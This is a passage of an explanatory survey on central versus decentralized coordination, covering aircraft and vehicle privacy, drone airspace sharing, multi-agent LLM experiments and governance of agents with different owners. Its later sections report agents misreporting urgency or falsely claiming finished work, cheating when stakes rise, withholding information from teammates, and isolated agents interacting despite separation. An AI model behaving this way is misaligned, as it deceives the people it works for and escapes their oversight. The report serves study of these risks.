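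Changing the address on every flight would help most. In a fleet of 100 aircraft, doing so left less than 1% trackable after 42 days, whereas changing it every 28 days left 69% trackable after 100 days. But aircraft owners would need a much simpler procedure for changing addresses. In 2023 Strohmeier still listed too few participants and too few address changes among the program's faults. He also called the program a honeypot, because a temporary address draws attention to an aircraft whose owner wants privacy.

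*Classi-Fly* suggests that giving all aircraft worldwide random addresses and pseudonymous registrations could prevent consistent tracking. Some authority would have to assign the addresses and record which aircraft has which, because air traffic controllers need to know. More central administration might therefore give aircraft more privacy from the public.

### Safety messages between cars

Cars that warn each other by radio have a similar problem. They broadcast their position, speed and heading in safety messages, called Basic Safety Messages in the United States and Cooperative Awareness Messages in Europe. Standards bodies suggest sending them one to ten times a second, according to *A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (2017). The messages are unencrypted because any car nearby may need to read them. Most cars have one regular driver, so a record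 of a car's messages usually shows where one person went.

Each message carries a digital signature so that nobody can send fake ones. To keep the signature from identifying the car, an authority gives the car a supply of pseudonyms, which prove that the sender is a genuine car without revealing which one. The car uses one for a while and then switches to the next. It has to change its network addresses at the same moment, because an unchanged address would link the two pseudonyms.

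Changing pseudonyms may not be enough to prevent tracking. A car driving at 20 meters per second and sending ten messages a second moves 2 meters between messages. If pseudonym X disappears and pseudonym Y appears 2 meters farther along the same lane at the same speed, an eavesdropper can safely assume that both belong to the same car.

The car could stop transmitting while it switches. In three seconds of silence it would travel 60 meters, perhaps past a junction where other cars turn off, and the eavesdropper might confuse it with one of them. But the cars around it would get no warnings from it during those three seconds, and *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks* (2020) objects to silent periods for this reason. It adds that a car that chooses for itself when to switch can become recognizable by its habits.

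Researchers have therefore proposed ways for cars to switch pseudonyms together. An authority can issue pseudonyms that expire at the same moment for every car. Cars can also switch inside a zone where they encrypt their messages with a shared key, so they can still warn each other but outsiders can't read the messages. Both methods need more coordination than letting each car decide for itself when to switch, and an authority that issues all the pseudonyms might be able to link each car's pseudonyms.

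*Context-based Pseudonym Changing Scheme for Vehicular Adhoc Networks* (2016) tested pseudonym changes against a simulated eavesdropper that could hear every car. Drivers chose a low, normal or high level of privacy, and the cars adapted to their surroundings. The scheme achieved a practical compromise between privacy and the quality of safety information. But a car that hides more gives worse information to all the cars around it, including those whose drivers chose less privacy.

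### What an intersection manager learns

With a reservation manager at the intersection, cars don't need to broadcast their status to everyone. *A Comprehensive Survey on Cooperative Intersection Management for Heterogeneous Connected Vehicles* (Gholamhosseinian and Seitz, 2022) lists this as an advantage of central control because it reduces network load.

Coordinating through a central manager can also reduce what bystanders learn. On a 20-minute drive through 40 intersections, a car that broadcasts ten times a second sends 12,000 messages that anyone within range can read. A car that only makes reservations needs as few as 40 requests, and it can encrypt them so that only the manager can read them. Cars might also send safety messages, which would remove most of this advantage.

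However, an eavesdropper would need receivers all over a city to follow a car across it. A city that runs every intersection manager already has them and could record the whole trip, including the turns. A manager needs data on which tiles are taken and when, but not on who is crossing, so a car could use a new number at each intersection. That would give limited protection in light traffic. If a car leaves one intersection at 15 meters per second, and a car reaches the next one, 300 meters away, 20 seconds later, it is probably the same car. Deleting each reservation once the car has left would be safer, but drivers would have to trust the city to do it.

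Cars that send no messages, as in Khoury and Khoury's scheme, avoid both kinds of record. They still need sensors, and the cars' owners could store what the sensors detect.

### A shared index for drones

Many competing companies operate drones, and they may not want to share their routes with each other or with a single coordinator. F3548, a standard from ASTM International, describes a federated alternative. Each operator uses a service provider that plans its flights, and the providers find each other through a shared index called the Discovery and Synchronization Service. InterUSS, an open-source project, maintains software for the index, and this software doesn't require personal data, according to *An Overview of the Drone Open-Source Ecosystem* (2021).

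Suppose a pharmacy wants its drone provider, North, to deliver medicine between 10:00 and 10:10. A second provider, South, has a drone inspecting a bridge along the route, and a third, East, only has flights across town.

1. The pharmacy gives North the route. North turns it into blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time.
2. North asks the index which other flights overlap with these blocks. The index replies that South has one and tells North how to reach South's server.
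3. North asks South for details. South replies that its drone will be at the bridge from 10:04 to 10:20, at up to 60 meters.
4. North's drone would have crossed the bridge at 10:06 at a height of 50 meters, so North raises that part of the route to 90 meters.
5. North registers the plan in the index and shows that it has seen the latest version of South's plan. If another provider has registered an overlapping flight in the meantime, the index refuses, and North has to check again.

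The index doesn't plan routes or decide whether two flights conflict. It only makes sure that providers work from current information, like the software in the first section that rejects edits based on an outdated file. The information ends up in different places:

| Who | What they learn about the delivery |
| --- | --- |
| North | The full route and the operator |
| The index | The approximate airspace and time, and that the flight belongs to North |
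| South | The flight's details, if South checks for conflicts near the bridge |
| East | Nothing, unless it plans a flight nearby |

None of the other parties needs the customer's name, but the end of the route may show which house received medicine. A provider could also map a competitor's deliveries by asking about large areas where it doesn't intend to fly. Privacy therefore depends partly on limiting such queries. People on the ground can learn about the flight too, because US rules require most drones to broadcast an identification number and their position.

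Federation also slows planning. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (2025) tested what happens when two providers plan overlapping flights at the same time. The one that finishes first registers its flight, and the other must restart its check with the new information. In one baseline scenario, the same provider lost this race every time. The index kept accepted flights free of conflicts, but the study expresses doubt that this kind of race will work well with much more traffic. A central planner could order the requests, but it would need to know every route.

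Shared plans are the first layer of protection. Drones also have to keep apart when wind or a fault takes them off their plans and, as a last resort, avoid each other using onboard equipment. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) points out that current designs don't specify the radio channel, message format or authentication for direct messages between drones in flight. The information drones would reveal to each other in these messages is therefore still undecided.

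### Drone rules in late 2026

In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects the rules to open up such flights for deliveries, emergency response and inspections. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under White House review on December 3, 2026, four days before the legal deadline. It had been there since July 10.

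Under the proposal, pilots of crewed aircraft who keep their position private by not broadcasting it would have to give way to drones under certain conditions. Aircraft near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas would be exempt. The FAA reopened the comment period in January specifically for this part of the proposal and for the rules on broadcasting equipment.

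The European Union's rules for drone traffic, called U-space, have applied since January 2023, but only in airspace that a country has designated for it. *Integrating Vertidrome Management Tasks into U-space* (2023) explains that a flight authorization service resolves conflicts there before takeoff. Crewed aircraft that enter this airspace without receiving air traffic control service must transmit their position electronically, which helps protect the drones.

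### Measuring who learned what

*Valuations of Possible States (VPS)*, by Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2005), measured how much privacy people lose when their software assistants schedule a meeting. The measure counts the possibilities an observer can rule out.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla want to meet at 9:00 or 16:00. Ann may be free at both times, only at 9:00, only at 16:00 or at neither, so Ben's assistant starts with four possibilities. One simple version of the measure is

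privacy loss = (4 − possibilities left) / 3.

| What Ben's assistant learns about Ann | Possibilities left | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| She can't come at 9:00 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Her full availability | 1 | 1 |

Each of the three people can lose privacy to the other two, so there are six possible losses, and the group's score is the average of those losses. If Ben and Carla send their calendars to Ann's assistant and it chooses the time, two of the six losses are complete and the score is 1/3.

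Maheswaran and colleagues compared this central solution with two distributed methods. Three assistants had to schedule one meeting for everyone and another for only two people. The private information was how much each person valued each time slot.

In the first distributed method, OptAPO, each assistant begins by exchanging constraints with the assistants it is linked to. One assistant was linked to both others, so four of the six losses were complete after this step and the score was at least 2/3. In the second method, SynchBB, assistants pass a partial schedule and its running total value along a chain. An assistant never sends its full list of preferences, but others can infer some of them from the totals. For example, an assistant that knows the total before and after Carla's contribution can subtract one from the other and learn how she values that slot.

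Maheswaran and colleagues scored SynchBB with six formulas. On five of them, its loss was between 0.45 and 0.9, well above the central solution's 1/3. It came close to the central solution only on the sixth, which measures how likely an observer is to guess a person's entire schedule. That formula gives a low loss even when an observer learns a lot. An observer who starts with 10,000 possible schedules has to narrow them down to 20 before the loss reaches 5%.

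Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues concluded in a longer article, *Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Reasoning* (2006), that decentralization alone does not protect privacy better than centralization. The agents also have to be uncertain about how the others' constraints are connected. If Ben's assistant doesn't know who else is invited, it can't tell whose preferences went into a total.

One weakness of the comparison is that the score of 1/3 ignores what people can infer from the result. If the three agree on 16:00, everyone knows that the others are free then, which leaves two possibilities for each person. In the example with two times, this raises the central score from 33% to 78% and OptAPO's from 67% to 89%. The central solution still does better, but by much less.

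The average also doesn't show how concentrated the information is. With N people, the central score is 1/N, so for a thousand people it would be only 0.001, even though one party knows all their calendars. Someone who fears a data leak or a government request might reasonably prefer to reveal a little to each of many neighbors rather than everything to one coordinator. Maheswaran and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if people trust some recipients more than others.

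### Checking for conflicts without revealing plans

Cryptography can let agents find out whether their plans conflict without showing them to anyone. Suppose Ann is busy at 9:00, which counts as 1, and Ben and Carla are free, which counts as 0. Each splits their number into three random digits whose sum ends in that number, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| Number to hide | For Ann | For Ben | For Carla |
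| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann: 1 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Ben: 0 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Carla: 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Last digit of the sum | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Each person announces only the last digit of their column's sum. The three digits add up to 11, which ends in 1, so one person is busy at 9:00. Ben can't tell whether it is Ann or Carla, and Carla can't tell whether it is Ann or Ben.

This takes six private messages per time slot with three people and 999,000 with a thousand, whereas a thousand people reporting to a coordinator would send only a thousand messages. If one person drops out halfway, the others get no result. Sending the digits to three outside servers would take 3,000 messages, but the servers could reconstruct everything if they pooled what they received. Maheswaran and colleagues note that earlier cryptographic methods needed several external servers, which are not always available.

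The extra messages matter less for a meeting next week or a drone flight in an hour than for two cars that will reach an intersection in four seconds. Drone providers could use a similar check to learn whether two routes overlap without exchanging details. But each yes-or-no answer reveals something about the other route, so a provider could map a competitor's route by submitting enough invented flights, each covering one block of airspace.

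## Experiments with centralized and decentralized teams of AI agents

Language-model agents working on a shared task have to divide the work, avoid interfering with each other and combine their results. An orchestrator can coordinate this, or the agents can do it themselves. Researchers can switch between these arrangements by changing the team's program, so they can test each one with the same model and task, which would be very difficult with a railway.

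### The same models in five arrangements

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, or sets of test tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- Independent: three agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs.
- Decentralized: three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- Centralized: an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and checks it, for up to five rounds.
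- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which also send each other some messages.

One model was no longer available for the two software benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. All of them had the same prompts and tools, and an average reasoning budget of 4,800 tokens per task. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The table shows how often a single agent succeeded and how much each team raised or lowered that rate:

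| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, centralized teams did 19.2% worse than a single agent.

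The financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One can read the news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, the steps depend on each other. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting, which was the only necessary part.

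Independent teams gained 57% on the financial questions without exchanging messages. Most of the benefit came from having more agents search, and coordination added the rest. Unequal step limits may also have contributed. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a decentralized team could take 27 in total and a centralized team 45.

Neither form of coordination was better overall. Decentralized teams did better on browsing, office tasks and planning, and centralized teams did better on finance and software. The software result rests on only 20 tasks per configuration, so each success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also tested both kinds of team on the browsing tasks with three newer models. With GPT-5.2 the two tied, with Gemini 3 Pro the decentralized team scored higher (50% to 44%), and with Gemini 3 Flash the centralized team scored higher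 (48% to 40%).

The study's main teams had at most four agents, including the orchestrator, and nearly all its models date from 2025 or earlier. All the agents in a team worked for the same owner and toward the same goal.

### Turns, messages and tokens

Coordination made the teams much slower and more expensive. A turn here is one step of reasoning and the response to it:

| | Single | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
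| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Extra turns | – | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Messages per turn | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Successes per token, single agent = 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Average success | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |

Decentralized and centralized teams took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent and succeeded about equally often. The averages for the single agent and the centralized team match those of the first four benchmarks alone, so they seem to leave out the two software benchmarks, where centralized teams did worse.

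The centralized and decentralized teams both exchanged about 11 messages per task. The numbers are so close because the teams were small. A round takes six messages whether three agents each write to the other two or an orchestrator writes to three agents and each replies. With 16 agents, a round would take 240 messages in a decentralized team and 32 in a centralized one. A test with three agents therefore can't show how the two arrangements compare in a large fleet.

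Agents also have to read what the others write. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent answers one could buy with the tokens that a debate uses:

k = KT + (T − 1) K(K − 1) r,

where K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer. If questions and answers are equally long, r is 0.5, and a debate of two rounds costs:

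| Agents | Equivalent number of independent answers | Per agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 16 | 152 | 9.5 |

Kim and colleagues ran a small side test with up to nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, results peaked at seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the decentralized team peaked earlier, and the centralized team improved little beyond five agents.

### What the error figures measure

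The study's most repeated finding is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These numbers do not compare failure rates, although *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), for example, describes them as the team's error rate divided by the single agent's.

They can't be that. A single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. Kim and colleagues estimated the figures from the tokens in the agents' execution traces, the step-by-step records of their work. The figures are meant to capture how much extra work coordination failures cause. For actual task failures, Kim and colleagues report an amplification of about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the previous section give similar or lower values:

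| | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amplification estimated from traces | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Failures compared with a single agent | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

Independent teams did fail more often than the others, but by a fifth rather than by a factor of four.

The trace measure also did not significantly predict success on its own (p = 0.66), only in combination with the single agent's success rate (p = 0.02). Where a single agent already did well, higher amplification was associated with worse results. The study uses one trace value per arrangement for all benchmarks, so this analysis had only five different values and can't settle whether the spread of errors matters.

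### A checker that can fail

There is still a good reason to expect checking to help. Suppose a task has four parts, each part goes wrong 5% of the time, and a single wrong part ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the share of ruined results is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%.

Now an orchestrator checks every part and catches and repairs 80% of the errors. Only 1% of the parts are still wrong, and the share falls to

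1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.2)⁴ = 3.9%.

Banu gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ, for n parts that each fail with probability p and a checker that catches a share d of the errors. The formula assumes that the checker is always available and never does any damage itself. Without these assumptions, the results look like this:

| Checker | Ruined results |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.5% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 3.9% |
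| Same, but is down 5% of the time, and results go out unchecked | 4.7% |
| Same, but spoils 5% of results itself | 8.7% |
| Same, but spoils 15% of results itself | 18.3% |
| Catches only 40%, because it shares the agents' blind spots | 11.5% |

Short outages of the checker do little harm, since even the unchecked team gets most results right. The team could also hold back its results while the checker is down, in which case 3.7% would be wrong and 5% would be late. A checker that introduces errors is more dangerous, because it is the last to handle every result and nobody checks its work. If it spoils about 15% of the results, the team would do about as well without it.

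An orchestrator may miss its agents' mistakes, because language models make many of the same errors and the orchestrator often runs the same model as the agents it checks.

Agents can also check each other. If two peers each catch 55% of errors independently, together they catch about 80%, as many as the orchestrator. If one peer drops out, 8.7% of results are ruined, compared with 18.5% when a team loses its only checker. But if both peers miss the same errors, the second adds nothing, and 8.7% of results are ruined even when both are working.

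The checker in this example removes nearly 80% of the failures, but in Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams whose agents or orchestrator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. Centralized teams were somewhat better at catching errors than decentralized ones. They left out needed context in 8.3% of cases and contradicted themselves in 9.1%, compared with 11.2% and 11.5% for decentralized teams, but their success rate was no higher.

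### When one agent is enough

Kim and colleagues concluded from their data that, as a rule of thumb, adding agents stops helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. On the two software benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat a single agent for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But the statistical effect behind the threshold is no longer significant once the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105).

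A simple model from *PACE* shows why debate might make strong agents less accurate. In every round, some wrong agents switch to the right answer and some right agents switch to a wrong one. Suppose 30% of the wrong agents and 20% of the right agents switch. If 40% of a group starts right, 50% is right after one round. If 70% starts right, only 65% is. Both groups move toward 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%, so debate helps groups that start below this level and harms those that start above it.

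Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule in a setting the original study did not cover. Their agents handled about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a phone company. In the centralized team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, one agent operated the database and another gave advice on company policy. Yang and Shi limited the number of tokens the team could write, based on how many a single agent used.

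The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and company, and tied in the other. Averaged over the 12 combinations in the main analysis, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, it at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. Checking didn't measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, though such a reduction was the main reason to expect the team to do better.

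Yang and Shi's result is evidence against this design more than against orchestrators in general. The orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi had prepared a corrected version but did not run the full experiment with it.

Many studies make teams look good by comparing them with a single answer from a single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and could also be compared with a stronger baseline that used several answers. In 53 of them, the team had no advantage over the stronger baseline. In one of the audited studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. A majority vote on the five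 agents' first answers, before any debate, would have been right 74.7% of the time, so the improvement came from having five agents, and the debate reduced it by about three points.

The theoretical reason for this is that when all agents receive the same information, their messages can't contain evidence that the others lack. The messages can only prompt further thinking, which an agent can also do alone. In contrast, each car at an intersection or drone over a city has information about its own position and plans that the others lack. Benchmarks that give every agent the same question therefore test only part of what a coordinator does in a fleet.

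Agents also have difficulty when they divide work among themselves. *CooperBench* (2026) found that cooperating coding agents did much worse than one agent given the same total work. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) used tasks that one agent could solve alone, so any loss had to come from coordination. It attributed some of the losses to communication failures that better instructions could fix, such as not asking a partner for information.

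### Between central and decentralized control

Peng and colleagues tested fifteen degrees of central control, on their scale from 0 to 1, with five agents and a single model. No setting was best everywhere, but an intermediate one had the highest accuracy in five of six tests, which might suggest that mixing central and local control is a good idea.

The detailed results point to another explanation. At some intermediate settings, nearly all the work goes to one team, and the only difference from the ends of the scale is that a program splits the task first. These settings allow a direct comparison of the two teams, with accuracy in percent for the centralized team first and the decentralized team second:

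| Questions | Whole task | Large pieces | Small pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 21.7 / 95.3 | 74.7 / 88.7 | 75.0 / 88.3 |
| Math contests (AIME) | 61.9 / 48.1 | 65.9 / 58.1 | 60.0 / 58.1 |
| Many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 66.2 / 84.1 | 84.1 / 83.9 | 82.4 / 85.6 |
| Graduate-level questions (RBench-T) | 55.8 / 55.4 | 73.0 / 68.3 | 63.3 / 69.8 |
| SMFR, a further collection | 24.3 / 4.2 | 36.5 / 29.5 | 41.1 / 34.4 |

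On four of the five sets, splitting the task brought the two teams' results much closer together. It raised the centralized team's accuracy on the reasoning puzzles from 21.7% to about 75%, although the same team did almost all the work. How the task was split apparently mattered more than which team handled the pieces. Peng and colleagues also think splitting may have contributed, but note that other parts of the process changed at the same time.

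The program that splits the task is a central planner even when every piece goes to the decentralized team, because it defines the pieces and combines the answers. The agents handle the rest. Small pieces gave more consistent results across runs than large ones.

### A shared store instead of an orchestrator

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, removed both the orchestrator and the direct messages. In their system, ScaleMAS, agents communicate only through a searchable store:

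1. An agent that finishes a piece of work publishes a short message with the result and references to the earlier messages it used.
2. Another agent searches the store and gets a limited number of results, however large the store has become.
3. It can follow the references to see what a result is based on.
4. Messages that others cite rise in the search results. Their weight fades when agents stop citing them.

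Nobody assigns tasks or approves results. The store holds shared information but doesn't plan, give permission or intervene, much like the index that drone operators use to find each other's flights.

The limit on search results addresses the reading problem in debates. On a web-research benchmark, when a debating team of agents running Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, grew from two to sixteen agents, token use rose from 5.6 million to 48.5 million per question, while accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%. With the store, accuracy rose from 38.1% for one agent to 65.3% for sixteen. Eight agents took only about 5.4 times as many turns as one, because they reused each other's results.

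About half of this gain came from giving each agent an organized, searchable record of its own messages, and the rest came from sharing messages between agents. With four agents, accuracy was 38.0% with no store, 46.8% when each agent could search only its own messages, and 55.1% with the shared store.

Qi and colleagues also tested teams of up to 128 agents, again with the small model. The benefit of size depended on the task. On mathematical proofs, most of the improvement came with the first 16 agents, and success leveled off just below 60%. In a search for contradictions in software manuals, every doubling of the team helped, and 128 agents found 50.9% of the contradictions. The debating teams never found more than 7%. This second test favors large teams, because Qi and colleagues designed it to reward combining scattered information and it doesn't penalize false reports. They also tested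 a stronger model, Claude-5-Sonnet, in teams of up to eight agents. In a harder version of the search, eight agents found 57.5% of the contradictions, compared with 10.6% for one agent.

These results contrast with *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where older models passed their work along a chain or debated. In algebra, for instance, accuracy rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. The best team size evidently depends on how the agents communicate.

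### Losing agents midway

To simulate unreliable agents, Qi and colleagues made each agent miss each step with a fixed probability. When agents were absent 80% of the time, a team of eight with the shared store solved 22% of the proofs, and a single agent solved 2%. The team solved 49% when every agent was present. An absent agent's messages stay in the store, so the others can continue from them and the agent can catch up when it returns.

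A team with a central coordinator lost more than half of its score when agents were absent 20% of the time. The coordinator was absent as often as the other agents, and every result had to pass through it. If a task needs the coordinator at five particular steps, and the coordinator is present 80% of the time, it will be present at all five in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%).

This shows how badly a coordinator can do when it is as unreliable as the agents. Designers can make it more reliable, following the rule of the extra 9, or let it resume where it stopped. The experiment also never switched off the store, which all the agents depend on to communicate. The store may therefore be a single point of failure too, though a storage program is much simpler than an orchestrator and easier to copy. If it failed, the agents could presumably continue alone, with lower accuracy.

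A wrong message in the store is harder to deal with than a missing agent. If several agents cite it, it rises in the search results and more agents see it. On the research benchmark, the ranking mostly favored useful messages, since those that named a document with real evidence received about twice as many citations as those that named other documents. Qi and colleagues did not test an agent that publishes plausible but false results.

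### Agents that share space and time

A few experiments more closely resemble transport problems. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), three agents each planned part of the movements of a group of robots, and a coordinator corrected conflicting proposals. The team found collision-free plans in every run and did better than a single agent that planned for all the robots. Without the corrections, the same three agents rarely avoided collisions. The coordinator had such a large effect because a good path for one robot depends on where the others are going.

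A central coordinator needs time to read the observations of all the agents and choose their actions, and the situation may change before it has finished. *ROAR* (2026) compared central and decentralized control of agents that cooperate in a shooter game. When the game waited for each move, central control improved the agents' performance. When the game ran in real time, in steps of 40 milliseconds, central control brought little or no benefit and was sometimes worse. The language model that managed an intersection in LIDSA was too slow to steer traffic directly.

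Agents can sometimes settle who goes first without a coordinator or negotiation, as drivers do when they all apply the same rule. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) studied agents that were pursuing the same goal and had to decide separately which of them should get it. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed more than 90% of the time in the first round. With every model, teams finished sooner on average than under a fixed rule that favored the lowest-numbered agent. However, the two weakest models did worse than a simple program that used no language model.

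Agreement also requires agents to share what they know. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, researchers told agents to maximize their group's revenue, and agents lost nothing by helping a teammate. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing made them more cooperative. Agents with different owners may have real reasons to withhold information.

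## Proposals for overseeing agents that belong to different owners

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which competitors cause the problem from the first section, restaurants that are fully booked but mostly empty. It is set in San Francisco in 2027, and every system in it does exactly what its owner wanted. Three rival AI booking systems learn to reserve tables that nobody intends to use. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices because demand seems high.

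If one company owned all three booking systems, it could tell them to stop. Competing owners would each lose tables by stopping alone, and none can inspect the others' systems to check that they have stopped.

Even a large participant sees little of the activity in a shared marketplace. If ten companies each run ten agents there, the 100 agents form 4,950 pairs, of which 4,500 pair agents with different owners. One company's agents are in 945 of the pairs, or 19%. The company can see both sides of only the 45 pairs within its own fleet, which is less than 1% of the total.

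Agents may also misreport, for example by exaggerating how urgently they need a shared resource or falsely claiming to have finished a job. They may get a better deal this way without risking a collision, unlike a driverless car that lies about when it will leave an intersection. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the owner may not know about the misreporting, since an agent can develop such a strategy while it works. An agent can also behave honestly for a long time and cheat when the stakes are highest.

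Keeping agents apart isn't a reliable solution either. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in an August 2026 investigation that agents meant to be isolated from each other had interacted.

### Three levels of common rules

Australia's industry department funded the report by Reid and colleagues, who work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization. It is a framework for analyzing risks rather than government policy, and it doesn't prescribe particular controls. It sorts fleets by the rules that any two agents in them have in common:

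| Setting | Who makes the rules | Why agents can trust each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One owner | The owner | The owner knows where each agent came from |
| Several owners with an agreement | The owners together, or a platform they all use | Someone enforces the agreement |
| Open internet | Nobody, though owners may adopt the same standards | They can't, beyond what they are able to verify |

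The middle setting, which Reid and colleagues call federated governance, can have a single coordinator, such as a company that runs a marketplace. They compare this setting to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which two national regulators and two air traffic control systems can handle routinely because ICAO has given them common rules.

### A purchase between two companies

In one of the report's examples, a company sends an agent to a marketplace to buy server hardware and authorizes it to spend $20,000. During several days of negotiation with a seller's agent, an employee notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its limit only at the start. Suppose it then agrees to pay $14,000. The company can't cancel the purchase by itself, because the seller may already be shipping the goods.

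Reid and colleagues divide the possible controls into three layers:

| Layer | Before the deal | After the deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each company | The agent checks its limit again before committing, and a person approves large purchases | An employee blocks the agent from making further deals |
| The agreement | All participants define terms such as "place order" and "delivery" in the same way | An arbitrator settles disputes under known rules |
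| Shared infrastructure | Both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format | The deal becomes final only after a waiting period |

The simplest remedy here is in the buyer's own layer, since checking the limit again would have stopped the deal. The other layers matter more when the other company is at fault. If the seller's agent reports a delivery that never took place, changing the buyer's own agent won't help.

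To investigate such a dispute, someone has to combine the two companies' records. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company keep a cryptographically signed log of its own agents' actions, so that it can't change the log later without being detected. A signature proves who made a statement but not that the statement is true, so the seller could sign a false delivery record, though it couldn't later deny signing it.

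The waiting period gives people time to catch a mistake that two agents made in seconds, but it also delays every correct purchase. Limiting the wait to large or unusual deals would avoid most of that delay.

On the open internet, the buyer would have only the first layer. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every unknown agent as potentially hostile. A good reputation proves little, because one owner can register many agents and have them praise each other, which is known as a Sybil attack. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners, an average of nearly 90 agents each.

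### Identities, certificates and ways to undo actions

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that making each agent safer is not enough. Driver training makes individual drivers safer, but roads also need traffic lights, roundabouts and emergency lanes. They propose similar shared equipment for agents, including:

- A link between an agent and the person or company responsible for it, like a car's license plate. The link doesn't have to be public.
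- An ID for each running copy of an agent, since two copies of the same model can have different users. If an agent splits a harmful task among several helpers, their IDs could lead investigators back to it.
- Certificates that describe an agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive data.
- Separate channels for agents. If a malicious message started spreading from agent to agent, a shop could close the agents' channel while people continued to shop.
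- Ways to reverse an agent's actions, as banks do with fraudulent payments.

These tools would let a coordinator see what agents do, grant or refuse them access, and intervene. The coordinator wouldn't have to plan for the agents, so it wouldn't need to know what each owner wants.

Many of the tools work only if most owners adopt them. An ID, for example, is useless if nobody else recognizes it. Reversal is useful even before most owners adopt it, but it can't undo physical harm, and merchants whose orders might be reversed will find it hard to predict demand. Reversal may also make owners careless, because someone else bears part of the cost of their agents' mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest treating reversal like insurance, with premiums and deductibles.

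Certificates can mislead. TRUSTe often certified websites' privacy practices without checking them. One study that Chan and colleagues cite found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Dishonest sites have more to gain from a certificate than honest ones, so a certifier that doesn't check will tend to attract them.

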